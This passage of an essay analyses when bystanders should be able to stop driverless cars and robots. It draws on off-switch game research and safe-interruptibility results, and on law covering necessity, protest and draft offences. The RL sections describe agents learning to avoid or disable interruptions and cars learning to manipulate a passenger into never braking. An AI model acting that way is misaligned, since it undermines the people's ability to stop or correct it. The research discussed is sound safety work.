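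Although the vehicle was designed to resist exploitation, the safety operator inside had to make three emergency stops. The three participants involved had found that the operator would always stop for them. All three said they had been testing the operator on purpose and would not have been so aggressive without one.

A threat also deters only people who notice it. The National Federation of the Blind UK told the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission that automated vehicles must be able to detect people with white canes who cannot see oncoming traffic. A blind pedestrian would face the extra risk without getting the warning. A rescuer who saw the warning and stepped out anyway would face the same risk, because the vehicle cannot determine why she is in its path.

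### The off-switch game

In the crossing game, every stop counts as a loss for the car. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) considers the possibility that a machine is about to cause harm that its software hasn't detected.

"The Off-Switch Game" models a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but the robot is uncertain what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human can let it go ahead or switch it off.

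Suppose the planned action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, and switching off is worth nothing. These figures are invented, but they show why waiting can pay:

- Acting immediately is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7.
- Waiting for a human who always judges correctly is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.

The extra 2 comes from the harmful actions the human prevents. If the robot were certain the action was good, it would gain nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

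Humans make mistakes, so the researchers also derive a formula for imperfect ones. If the robot's uncertainty about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of waiting is

*σ*² × *R* − |*μ*| × *P*

*R* measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action as its value rises, and *P* is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is therefore most useful when the robot is very uncertain and the human's decisions closely follow what is good. If the human presses the switch at random, the press carries no information about the action's value, so *R* is zero and waiting can only do harm.

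Their example of a bad judge is a toddler riding alone in a driverless car to preschool. Giving the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the child is unlikely to understand what has gone wrong. A robot that is too uncertain will also defer so often that it becomes inefficient, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the balance that designers have to find.

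### Strangers at the switch

In the off-switch game, the person who can stop the robot is the one it is supposed to serve, but on a street that person could be anyone. Suppose a share *h* of these strangers would always stop the machine out of malice, while the rest would stop it only when they should. With the same invented figures, deferring is worth 9(1 − *h*), because a malicious stranger stops every good action and leaves a value of zero. This is more than the 7 from acting immediately only if *h* is below 2/9, or about 22 percent.

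A machine could allow many unnecessary stops before reaching that limit. If *h* were exactly 2/9, then 1,000 encounters would lead to 100 stops that prevented harm and 200 that did not. The benefit of the 100 would equal the loss from the 200, because a harmful action does twice as much harm as a good action does good.

Presumably far fewer than one in ten robotaxi actions are harmful. The limit falls as harmful actions become rarer, but rises if the harm is severe.

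| Chance that the action is harmful | Value if harmful | Acting immediately | Deferring to a sound judge | Deferring pays if *h* is below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | −20 | 7 | 9 | 22% |
| 1% | −20 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.1% | −20 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | −2,000 | 7.99 | 9.99 | 20% |

A robotaxi's faults are probably most like those in the last two rows. If the worst likely outcome is a blocked driveway, even a few vandals make deferring to bystanders a bad policy, but if the car might run someone over, deferring is worthwhile even when the public is much less trustworthy.

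Supporters of a specific offence can cite this result. If punishment reduces the number of malicious stops, developers can reasonably let strangers stop their machines. If it does not, companies may decide that strangers are too unreliable and build machines that ignore them.

But the law also affects people with good reasons to intervene. Suppose a harsh penalty frightens every honest bystander out of intervening but doesn't stop the most determined vandals. The honest people then let harmful actions go ahead, so deferring is worth 7(1 − *h*), which is less than 7 however few vandals there are. A law that deters honest bystanders but not determined vandals can therefore remove the whole benefit of a machine that gives way.

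The game also assumes that the robot counts all the harm it might do, but a company may count only the part it has to pay for. If it pays for a quarter, it would treat the −20 as −5 and value acting immediately at 8.5, so it would want its machines to defer only if *h* were below about 6 percent. Making the company pay for all the harm would restore the limit to 22 percent without punishing bystanders. Legal protection for the machines could have the opposite effect, because a company that can rely on the police to keep people away has less reason to find out which of them were right.

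### What the machine and the bystander each know

A bystander may see a manhole that the car's software has missed, while the car's sensors detect a motorcycle that she cannot see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) shows that when each side has information the other lacks, the machine's best strategy can be to sometimes ignore even a perfectly rational human.

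In one of their examples, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. It can tell whether the code is the old type or the new type, but only the user knows which operating system the computer runs. If the code doesn't match the operating system, old code fails harmlessly, but new code crashes the computer. Always asking the user before running the code is worth 1 on average, while asking only when the code is new is worth 1.75. A developer could apply the same reasoning to a delivery robot, making it give way most readily where a mistake would be serious, such as at a road crossing.

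Garber and colleagues also found that giving the human more information, or letting the two sides exchange limited messages, can make it best for the machine to defer less. But if either side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other can safely decide. A flashing light on a robotaxi is a very limited message, while a remote employee who can talk to the bystander and look through the car's cameras comes much closer to having all the information.

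Two papers from 2025 extend the theory. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* considers humans with imperfect judgment, and concludes that a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats the switch as an emergency stop whose value does not depend on the robot's task. The robot should never block a shutdown the human wants or cause one the human does not want. This is a good rule when only one human has legitimate authority over the robot, but applying it to every passer-by would give a prankster complete control over whether the car shuts down.

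Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*, tried to get information from real passers-by. They built a mock delivery robot and staged situations where it got stuck at an ambiguous obstacle, such as a puddle full of leaves. A pair of lenses then flipped open. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture with the obstacle highlighted and a request for help, and could answer aloud.

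The researchers tested the robot at three locations over nine days. Most people walked past at first. Adding a small waving flag did not increase engagement significantly, so the researchers added a two-note beep. They had avoided a spoken request because they did not want people to feel obliged to help. That is sensible for a robot stuck at a puddle, but a robotaxi blocking an ambulance should ask loudly for exactly what it needs.

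### Learning from interrupted trips

A machine that gives way today may not do so after more training. In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. If people keep stopping it before it finishes a task, it may learn to avoid them or to disable whatever they use to stop it.

A delivery robot might have a choice between a short route worth 10 points and a long one worth 8. On 40 percent of its trips by the short route, people make it turn back, and it gets only 4 points. If the robot uses a method called Sarsa, it learns from the action it actually takes next, including a forced one. Its estimate for the short route is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, which is less than 8, so it switches to the long route and avoids people without having been told to.

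Another method, Q-learning, values each step by the best action available next, even if someone then prevents the robot from taking it. It still values the short route at 10, so interruptions do not teach the robot to avoid that route. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proved in 2016 that Q-learning is already "safely interruptible" in this sense, and that a small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain, the proof holds only if there is a limit on how often interruptions occur. The robot still needs enough uninterrupted experience to learn its task.

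A robot should learn neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them. If a stop let it escape a task with a poor expected reward, it might learn to provoke one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a simple test of both problems, in which an agent crossing a grid has a 50 percent chance of being interrupted on one square. The test scores only uninterrupted runs, so avoiding the square does not raise the agent's score.

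Several machines learning together are harder to protect. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes two self-driving cars on the same road. Their software earns rewards for speed and loses them for getting too close to the car in front. Adam, a passenger in one car, sometimes brakes for safety, which slows both cars. Over time the cars learn to drive in a way that manipulates him into never braking. If Adam were malicious, he could also brake in a pattern that teaches the other car to drive dangerously.

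The same thing could happen to a fleet if its operator trains the software on every car's trips. A few nights of frequent coning in one city might teach cars elsewhere to keep away from cyclists, or to speed up when someone approaches carrying an object. A safely interruptible method would reduce this risk, but a manager could still look at a map of where people stop the cars and withdraw the service from those neighbourhoods.

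In the off-switch game, a stop is evidence that the machine's plan may be wrong, whereas under Orseau and Armstrong's result, the machine should learn as if the stop had not happened. An operator can follow both, though they seem to conflict. Training should not penalize the software for being stopped, so that it never learns to avoid people who might stop it. Separately, reviewers can look at why the person intervened. If there was a manhole that the software missed, they can add it to the training data as a hazard. If there was only a protester with a cone, the driving before the stop needs no correction.

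### A stop control for the public

Bystanders can stop many machines only by getting in their way. An outside button or a spoken command would be safer for the bystander, and easier for someone in a wheelchair. Developers could also wire the control separately from the driving software, so that a fault that keeps the car from detecting a person does not also disable the button. A button would work on a delivery robot or on a robotaxi that is stationary or crawling, but not on a car travelling at 30 miles an hour. Drones should not have a public control that shuts off their motors.

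Anyone should be able to use the control to pause a car briefly, since a person who sees a child under it has no time to prove who she is. A longer stop should require approval from the company's remote staff or an official. California's SB 1246 already gives officials stronger powers over the cars, so the public does not need the power to take one out of service for the night.

A machine can tolerate much more malice if the pause is short. In the earlier example, a malicious stop destroyed all 10 points of a good action. Suppose instead that it removes only 1 point, after which remote staff release the machine if the action is good and keep it stopped if not. Even if every stranger is malicious, deferring is then worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, more than the 7 from acting immediately.

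That result depends on staff who answer quickly and judge correctly, and Waymo's staff could not keep up with requests during San Francisco's power outage. A designer therefore has to decide what the car does if nobody answers. If it drives off, a rescuer loses her protection, but if it stays, a prankster could strand dozens of cars in one evening. One reasonable compromise is to let a person extend the pause by staying next to the car and pressing the button again. A rescuer would usually be willing to do that, and a prankster could hold only one car at a time.

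Whether the car should stop or move depends on what the bystander has seen. It must not move if someone may be under it, as in the Cruise crash of 2023, but it should move if it is blocking a fire engine. The control should therefore offer two commands, one to stop immediately and one to move out of the way. Several people in Han and colleagues' study of sidewalk robots asked for the second command.

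Each time someone uses the control, the machine should record the time and place, the command given, how long the stop lasted, whether a passenger was on board, and what the remote staff did. It should also ask why the person used it and save the answer, which would help regulators and the people who prepare training data. It doesn't need the person's name. Video of the person's face is useful after an attack, but keeping it after an ordinary stop would discourage people from using the control.

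Passengers need a way to override a stop requested by someone hostile. The men who blocked Amina Green's robotaxi could have stopped it just as easily with a public button. An alarm inside the car should immediately connect the passenger to a member of staff and cancel any pause a stranger has requested. If the car has just been in a collision, the pause should hold until staff have checked that nobody is underneath, because the passenger may not know.

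The override must never turn off the software that keeps the car from hitting people. It would therefore work against someone who has only pressed a button, but not against a man holding the bumper. The car could reverse slowly away from him if the road behind is clear, as a taxi driver might, but if his friends are standing there, the passenger would still have to wait for the police.

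## How an offence could separate sabotage from justified intervention

Suppose a woman puts a traffic cone on the hood of an empty robotaxi. She may be protesting, or she may have seen a fire hose lying across the street ahead. The union SEIU, which sponsored California's SB 1246, listed driving over fire hoses among the incidents that worried it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's analysis of the bill. The act looks the same either way, so a law that punishes only the protester has to depend on something else, such as what the woman caused, intended or believed.

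### What a drafter has to decide

A ban on touching a robotaxi without permission would cover someone who leans on a parked one. A ban on disabling it would cover putting a cone on its hood or paint over its sensors, but not standing in front of it. If the drafter lists particular acts, people will find others, such as holding up a printed stop sign. Defining the offence by its effect, as anything that stops or diverts the machine, would cover those acts, but it would also cover pedestrians who make a robotaxi stop by crossing the road.

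Requiring a harmful result would narrow the offence further. If delay is enough, the statute has to set a minimum length, or a moment's braking would count. Damage is easier to define, but requiring it would exclude cases where someone traps a passenger without damaging the car.

The result of a disruption also depends partly on luck, since the same cone in the same lane may do nothing one night and cause a crash the next. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission heard this objection when they proposed heavier penalties for developers whose wrongdoing leads to a death. FiveAI thought the penalty should reflect the risk a developer creates. The Bar Council accepted that punishing bad luck was irrational, but called this part of "our natural human moral compass". An offence of causing danger partly satisfies both views, because prosecutors can charge someone without waiting for a crash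 and the legislature can still add a heavier offence for deaths.

An offence can require prosecutors to prove more or less about a person's state of mind. The commissions wanted their offence of causing death or serious injury by interference to require proof that the person meant to interfere, but not that she foresaw the danger, and 76 percent of respondents agreed. That is reasonable when the danger would be obvious to anyone. For a harmless stop, prosecutors should also have to prove that the person's purpose was to stop the car, not just to cross the road.

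The woman who sees the hose has no official role, so she needs an exception for reasonable cause rather than one for people with lawful authority.

If one offence covers both putting a traffic cone on a driverless car and burning the car, its maximum sentence has to be high enough for arson, and the protester with the cone faces the same maximum. British courts treat obstruction and damage very differently. In a judgment published by the National Archives, three supporters of the climate group Just Stop Oil were sentenced for interfering with key national infrastructure. Two received community orders with 100 hours of unpaid work. The third received three months in prison for that offence and 24 months for throwing soup over Van Gogh's *Sunflowers*.

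### Necessity

Even without an exception in the statute, a bystander may be able to rely on necessity, a general defence for people who break the law to prevent a greater harm. The Model Penal Code, a template for many American criminal statutes, contains the best-known version, which the encyclopedia article *Justification* quotes. It protects a person who believes that her conduct is necessary to avoid a harm to herself or someone else, provided that:

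- the harm she is trying to avoid is greater than the one the law she breaks is meant to prevent;
- no other law provides a defence for that specific situation;
- the legislature has not plainly ruled the defence out.

The woman who puts a traffic cone on a car to protect a fire hose should meet this test. Cutting off a fire crew's water could kill people, while the cone deprives the company of an empty car for ten minutes. *Understanding Criminal Law* (Carolina Academic Press, 2022) explains that the judge or jury, rather than the woman herself, decides which harm is greater.

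The Code is only a model, and Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* documents that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any form of the defence. Courts can still recognise it without a statute. California's standard jury instruction, for example, requires the defendant to prove an emergency, the lack of an adequate legal alternative, and a belief that a reasonable person would share.

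States that have enacted the defence often narrow it. Hawaii State Legislature's *Choice of evils* requires the harm to be imminent. Delaware's statute, which appears in Pocket Law's *Justification — Choice of evils*, requires an emergency and an injury that is about to occur. The need to avoid that injury must also "clearly outweigh" the purpose of the law that was broken. A car rolling toward a hose meets these conditions, but a car stalled where it might block a fire engine later that evening probably does not.

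A badly written exception could leave a bystander with less protection than no exception, because a specific defence can displace the general one. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §703-302* describes a case in which a defendant could not argue choice of evils because the law on self-defence already dealt with his situation. Suppose a robotaxi statute exempts people who act "to prevent injury", and a man stops a car that is about to roll through a shop window. He has prevented property damage, not injury, so the exception doesn't cover him, but a court might still decide that it has replaced the general defence. The statute should therefore state that its exceptions add to existing defences.

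Courts usually reject the necessity defence when protesters raise it. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), protesters had disrupted a federal tax office in Tucson to oppose American aid to El Salvador. The appeals court held that necessity could never justify breaking a law that is not itself the target of the protest. It reasoned that courts cannot treat a lawful policy as a harm, that disrupting a tax office was unlikely to end the policy, and that the protesters could always lobby Congress.

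Each of these reasons would count against Safe Street Rebel. The state had lawfully permitted the cars, putting a cone on one car's hood for ten minutes could not revoke that permit, and the state's commission was taking comments. The woman who sees the hose differs on every point, because the harm is physical, her cone prevents it, and she has no time to write to anyone.

British judges have also restricted these arguments. The Canary, a campaigning news site, reports that in April 2023 a judge stopped two men from telling the jury that the climate crisis gave them a reasonable excuse for hanging a Just Stop Oil banner from the Queen Elizabeth Bridge.

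### Force in defence of people

The criminal law of self-defence is mostly about force against people. The Model Penal Code's version covers force against another person who is using unlawful force. A bystander who shoves a driverless car away from a child is damaging or moving property, so in a criminal court she would more likely rely on necessity than on self-defence. If the operator sues her, a civil court would consider whether she used reasonable means to protect herself or somebody else.

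In *Self-Defense Against Robots and Drones*, Froomkin and Colangelo (2015) thought it obvious in most cases that people may use force against a robot that is physically attacking them. They concentrated on harder cases, including robots that trespass or that people fear are spying on them. The law can treat such a fear as reasonable even if it is mistaken.

In an interview for GE's *Robot law preventing serious and subtle threats*, Froomkin said the usual test requires a person to judge in a split second whether the possible harm is roughly comparable to the machine's value. He said that "the fancier the drone looks, the less right you have to damage it".

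The Waymos that demonstrators destroyed in Los Angeles were worth about $100,000 each. On Froomkin's test, a man could wreck one to save a child but not to save his bicycle. Putting a cone on the car does far less harm, so a much smaller danger would justify it. The test therefore gives bystanders a good reason to choose the gentlest method that will work.

Privacy is more controversial. Froomkin and Colangelo argue that people should have fairly broad rights to defend their privacy themselves. The legal scholar Ryan Calo takes a narrower view in Stanford CIS's *Can you shoot down a drone on your land?*, saying that a person would probably need to face a physical threat, to someone or perhaps to property, before destroying a drone without risking a claim. A pedestrian who covers a robotaxi's cameras because she dislikes being filmed has a weak case on either view, because she is on a public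 street where people can already see her, and covering the cameras may strand a passenger.

Froomkin and Colangelo also wanted to reduce mistaken fears. On the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, they proposed markings that would make a drone's capabilities clear. A robotaxi could similarly signal that it has detected the hose and is about to stop, which would make the cone unnecessary.

### Free speech and assembly

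A protester may argue that punishing her violates her right to free speech. The leading American case on conduct that carries a message is *United States v. O'Brien* (1968). David O'Brien had burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War, and the US Supreme Court upheld his conviction. A law can restrict such conduct if:

- the government has the constitutional power to pass it;
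- it furthers an important or substantial government interest;
- that interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression;
- it restricts expression no more than is essential to that interest.

A ban on deliberately stopping robotaxis would probably pass this test, because keeping traffic moving and protecting passengers are substantial interests unrelated to protesters' views. The Court also refused to strike down the law O'Brien challenged on the basis of motives legislators might have had, so it would not matter much if the cone campaign had provoked the ban. But a statute that punished people for stopping cars in protest and not for doing so as a prank would have serious difficulty meeting the third condition.

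A ban on standing near the cars might also be struck down. In *McCullen v. Coakley*, the US Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that kept people off public streets and sidewalks around abortion clinics. The Court noted that the state already had a narrower provision against anyone who "knowingly obstructs, detains, hinders, impedes or blocks" a person entering or leaving. A robotaxi law modelled on that provision would let people wave signs beside a car but not block it.

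British law briefly looked more favourable to people who block roads. In *Director of Public Prosecutions v Ziegler and others* (2021), protesters had locked themselves together on one side of an approach road to a London arms fair, and police took about 90 minutes to remove them. The UK Supreme Court restored their acquittals because deliberate obstruction can be a lawful exercise of the right to protest. The court considered it relevant that the protest was peaceful and fairly short, targeted vehicles going to the fair, and left part of the road open.

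A cone on an empty robotaxi at the side of the road compares well with the protest in *Ziegler*, because it obstructs only one vehicle, owned by the company being protested against, for ten minutes. However, the offence in *Ziegler* had a defence of "lawful excuse", and courts have since narrowed the ruling's effect.

In *Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2022), the UK Supreme Court upheld a ban on trying to influence people in safe access zones around abortion clinics, even though the ban had no defence of reasonable excuse. The court held that legislators can define an offence so that any conviction will respect protest rights, and the trial court then does not have to weigh those rights again. It took into account that protesters could go elsewhere, that women visiting the clinics were a captive audience and that the maximum fine was £500. The captive-audience argument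 also applies to a robotaxi with a passenger inside, but not to an empty one.

Protesters who damage property have even less protection. After a jury acquitted four people who toppled a statue of the slave trader Edward Colston in Bristol, the government asked the Court of Appeal to clarify the law. In *Attorney General's Reference on a Point of Law No. 1 of 2022* (2022), the court concluded that human rights law does not protect violent protest, and that convicting someone of significant damage could not be disproportionate. It left open a possible exception for trivial damage. An arsonist could not use that exception, but someone who chalks a slogan on a robotaxi might try to rely on it.

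Parsons, in *Examining protestors rights*, calls the rulings that followed *Ziegler* "serious curtailments on the right to protest". He counts among them *Eastburn* (2023), in which a court held that a magistrate should have considered protest rights when sentencing a woman who sat down in a road, not when deciding whether she was guilty. Acting on conscience has traditionally counted in a protester's favour at sentencing, according to Garden Court Chambers' *Climate protest and conscientious motivation after R v Hallam*.

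In July 2026, the UK Supreme Court ordered the acquittal of six members of Animal Rebellion who had blocked a dairy for about four hours by chaining themselves to fencing or gluing themselves to a private road (*R v McCafferty and others*, 2026). The offence covered obstructing a public "right", and the dairy's staff and visitors only had permission to use the road. The court repeated the principle that nobody should face a criminal penalty on a doubtful reading of the law. If a robotaxi offence merely prohibited "interference", someone who had held up a picture of a stop sign could also argue that the wording didn't clearly cover what they did.

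### The alarm on a train

Railways have long let passengers stop a train. The *Regulation of Railways Act, 1868* required every company to provide a way for passengers to alert staff on trains that ran more than 20 miles without stopping. A company that failed to provide one faced a penalty of up to £10, and passengers faced a penalty for using it "without reasonable and sufficient cause".

Modern laws still use that phrase. Ireland's *Railway Safety Act 2005* allows a fine of up to €3,000, a month in prison, or both. Indian law allows up to a year in prison and normally sets a minimum fine of 500 rupees for a passenger's first offence, according to Patras Law Chambers' *Railways Act Offences* (2025). In Britain, RailAdvent's *Warning from Greater Anglia about emergency cord pulling* reports that the train company warned passengers of a £1,000 fine after some pulled the alarm because they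 had fallen asleep and missed their stop.

There is some evidence that most people used the alarm well. According to a 1938 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, about 200 passengers a year stopped British trains, the great majority because of genuine distress such as sudden illness. The report also describes a woman who pulled the cord after losing her false teeth while leaning out to shout goodbye. A magistrate might have struggled to decide whether that was reasonable and sufficient cause.

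Misuse can still cause a lot of delay. Rail Business Daily's *People needlessly setting off alarms held up trains for 30 hours* reports 176 incorrect activations on South Western Railway between December 2021 and May 2022. They caused nine cancellations and 1,825 minutes of delay, about ten minutes per activation. The article does not give the number of genuine emergencies, so the figures cannot show whether passengers had become less careful since 1938.

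The train alarm is a good model for a public stop control because the law requires the company to provide the alarm and passengers to have a good reason for using it. But a passenger who pulls the cord delays her own journey, and a guard can walk through the train to find out what happened. A passer-by who stops a robotaxi loses nothing and can leave before anyone arrives, so the penalty for misuse would be harder to enforce.

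### Three drafts and six cases

A legislature could write the offence in at least three ways:

- **Draft 1:** A person who intentionally interferes with an autonomous system commits an offence.
- **Draft 2:** A person who intentionally interferes with an autonomous system without reasonable cause, and so causes danger, damage or the confinement of a passenger, commits an offence.
- **Draft 3:** Any person may stop an autonomous system, but a person who does so without reasonable cause is liable to a civil penalty.

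The table applies each draft by itself. Ordinary offences such as arson would still exist alongside it.

| Case | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protester cones an empty car on a quiet street | Guilty | Not guilty | Civil penalty |
| Bystander cones a car about to drive over a fire hose | Guilty, unless necessity applies | Not guilty | No penalty |
| Man blocks a car to harass its rider | Guilty | Guilty | Civil penalty |
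| Vandal paints the sensors | Guilty | Guilty | Civil penalty if the car stops |
| Arsonist burns a parked car | Guilty | Guilty | Not covered |
| Child steps out for fun | Guilty, if old enough | Not guilty, unless the stop is dangerous | Civil penalty |

The offence in Draft 1 is the easiest to prove but the worst at separating sabotage from justified intervention. The woman who saves the hose has to rely on the necessity defence, which differs from state to state, or hope that nobody prosecutes her. The child is also guilty if she has reached the age of criminal responsibility, which is ten in England. Most of the conduct that Draft 1 rightly covers, such as arson, is already a crime.

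Draft 2 works well for the hose, the harasser, the paint and the fire. For operators, its main weakness is that a group could put cones on a hundred empty cars a night without committing this offence, as long as it chose quiet streets. People who think a harmless stop should not be a crime will see that as a strength. Putting a removable bag over the sensors would also fall outside the offence because, like a cone, it causes no damage.

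"Confinement" also needs a careful definition. Amina Green could perhaps have opened her car door, but two men were standing outside. The statute should cover keeping a vehicle from leaving when its passenger cannot safely get out. A protester might also put a traffic cone on a car with dark windows without realising that someone is inside. Under Draft 2 as written she is guilty, because she only has to intend the interference. It would be fairer to require that she knew someone might be inside and went ahead anyway. Safe Street Rebel's members would often have met that condition, since they knew the windows were hard to see through.

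A child who steps into the road could also commit the Draft 2 offence if the car brakes hard in front of a bus. A small child may not understand this danger, so the offence should apply to children only if they realised that the stop was dangerous.

Draft 3 gives the rescuer the clearest protection, because she can know before she acts that stopping the car is lawful. But it is far too lenient on the harasser, who might even answer a charge of false imprisonment by arguing that the law gave him a right to stop the car. The draft therefore must not permit damage or any stop meant to frighten or trap a passenger, and it must leave other offences in place.

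Protesters can also treat a civil penalty as a fee for disruption. If the penalty were $100, a group could disable ten cars with traffic cones for $1,000 and raise the money online. Civil cases usually require less proof than criminal ones, which makes the penalty easier to impose on a protester, but also on a rescuer who cannot quite prove what she saw.

Combining Drafts 2 and 3, with these corrections, would handle the six cases better than any single draft. The rescuer would act lawfully, and the protester would pay a civil penalty. The harasser, the vandal and the arsonist would face criminal charges. A child too young to understand the danger could get a warning.

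### When the bystander is wrong

Now suppose the woman puts a traffic cone on the car, but its records show that it had detected the hose and was already going to stop. She acted for a good reason, although she didn't prevent anything.

Laws treat such mistakes differently. Under the Model Penal Code, an honest belief that the act was necessary can be enough, but a careless belief is no defence to a crime that can be committed through carelessness. Pennsylvania has adopted this rule, which appears in Pocket Law's *Justification generally*. A woman who carelessly misjudged the danger could still use the defence against a charge of deliberate damage, but not against one of negligently endangering traffic. California's instruction on necessity is stricter, because it requires that a reasonable person would have shared her belief, whatever the charge.

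English law on criminal damage is more generous. A person has a lawful excuse if she honestly believed the owner would have consented had he known about the damage and its circumstances, even if her belief was unreasonable. Someone who breaks a robotaxi's sensor because she thinks the car is about to hit a child could plausibly say the company would have consented.

A protester could not defend damaging a robotaxi by arguing that the company would have agreed to the damage if it had understood the case against robotaxis. The Court of Appeal rejected this kind of argument in ICLR's *Attorney General’s Reference No 1 of 2023* (2024), which arose from a climate protest. Law and Religion UK's *Criminal damage and conscience* explains that the "circumstances" include the fact that the damage was part of a protest, but not the merits of the cause. A robotaxi statute could make the same distinction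 by requiring the bystander's belief to be about what the particular machine was about to do. A sincere belief that all robotaxis are deadly would then not be enough to justify stopping one.

However, the law should not require the harm to have been likely. Stopping a car is worthwhile if the chance that it will do harm, multiplied by the size of that harm, is greater than the harm done by stopping it. If losing the hose would be as bad as 2,000 minutes of delay, and stopping the car delays it by ten minutes, a 1 percent chance is enough, because the expected harm is equivalent to 20 minutes of delay. If a hundred women each faced that chance, all of them would be right to stop the car, although about 99 would turn out to have done so unnecessarily. A rule that punished people whenever the harm would not have happened would punish nearly all of them.

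A reasonable mistake should therefore be a complete defence, and the court should judge it by what the bystander could see, since she had no access to the car's software. If her mistake was honest but unreasonable, jail seems excessive because she was trying to help, but letting her off entirely would give careless people no reason to check before acting. A warning for the first such stop and a small civil penalty for later ones would be enough if nobody was in danger. If she runs onto a freeway because of a shadow and causes a crash, the danger offence should apply.

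The statute must also assign the burden of proof. South Australia and Singapore make the accused prove that they could not reasonably have known they were in the way. A similar rule would be hard on a bystander, because the company holds the video and the records of what the car detected. It would be fairer to require her only to explain what she saw, and then make the prosecution disprove her account. If the company refuses to release its records, the court could assume that they support her.

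A judge may also decide that her belief was absurd and keep it from the jury. The Court of Appeal (2024) has advised "considerable caution" before a judge does this, particularly when the defence depends on the defendant's state of mind.
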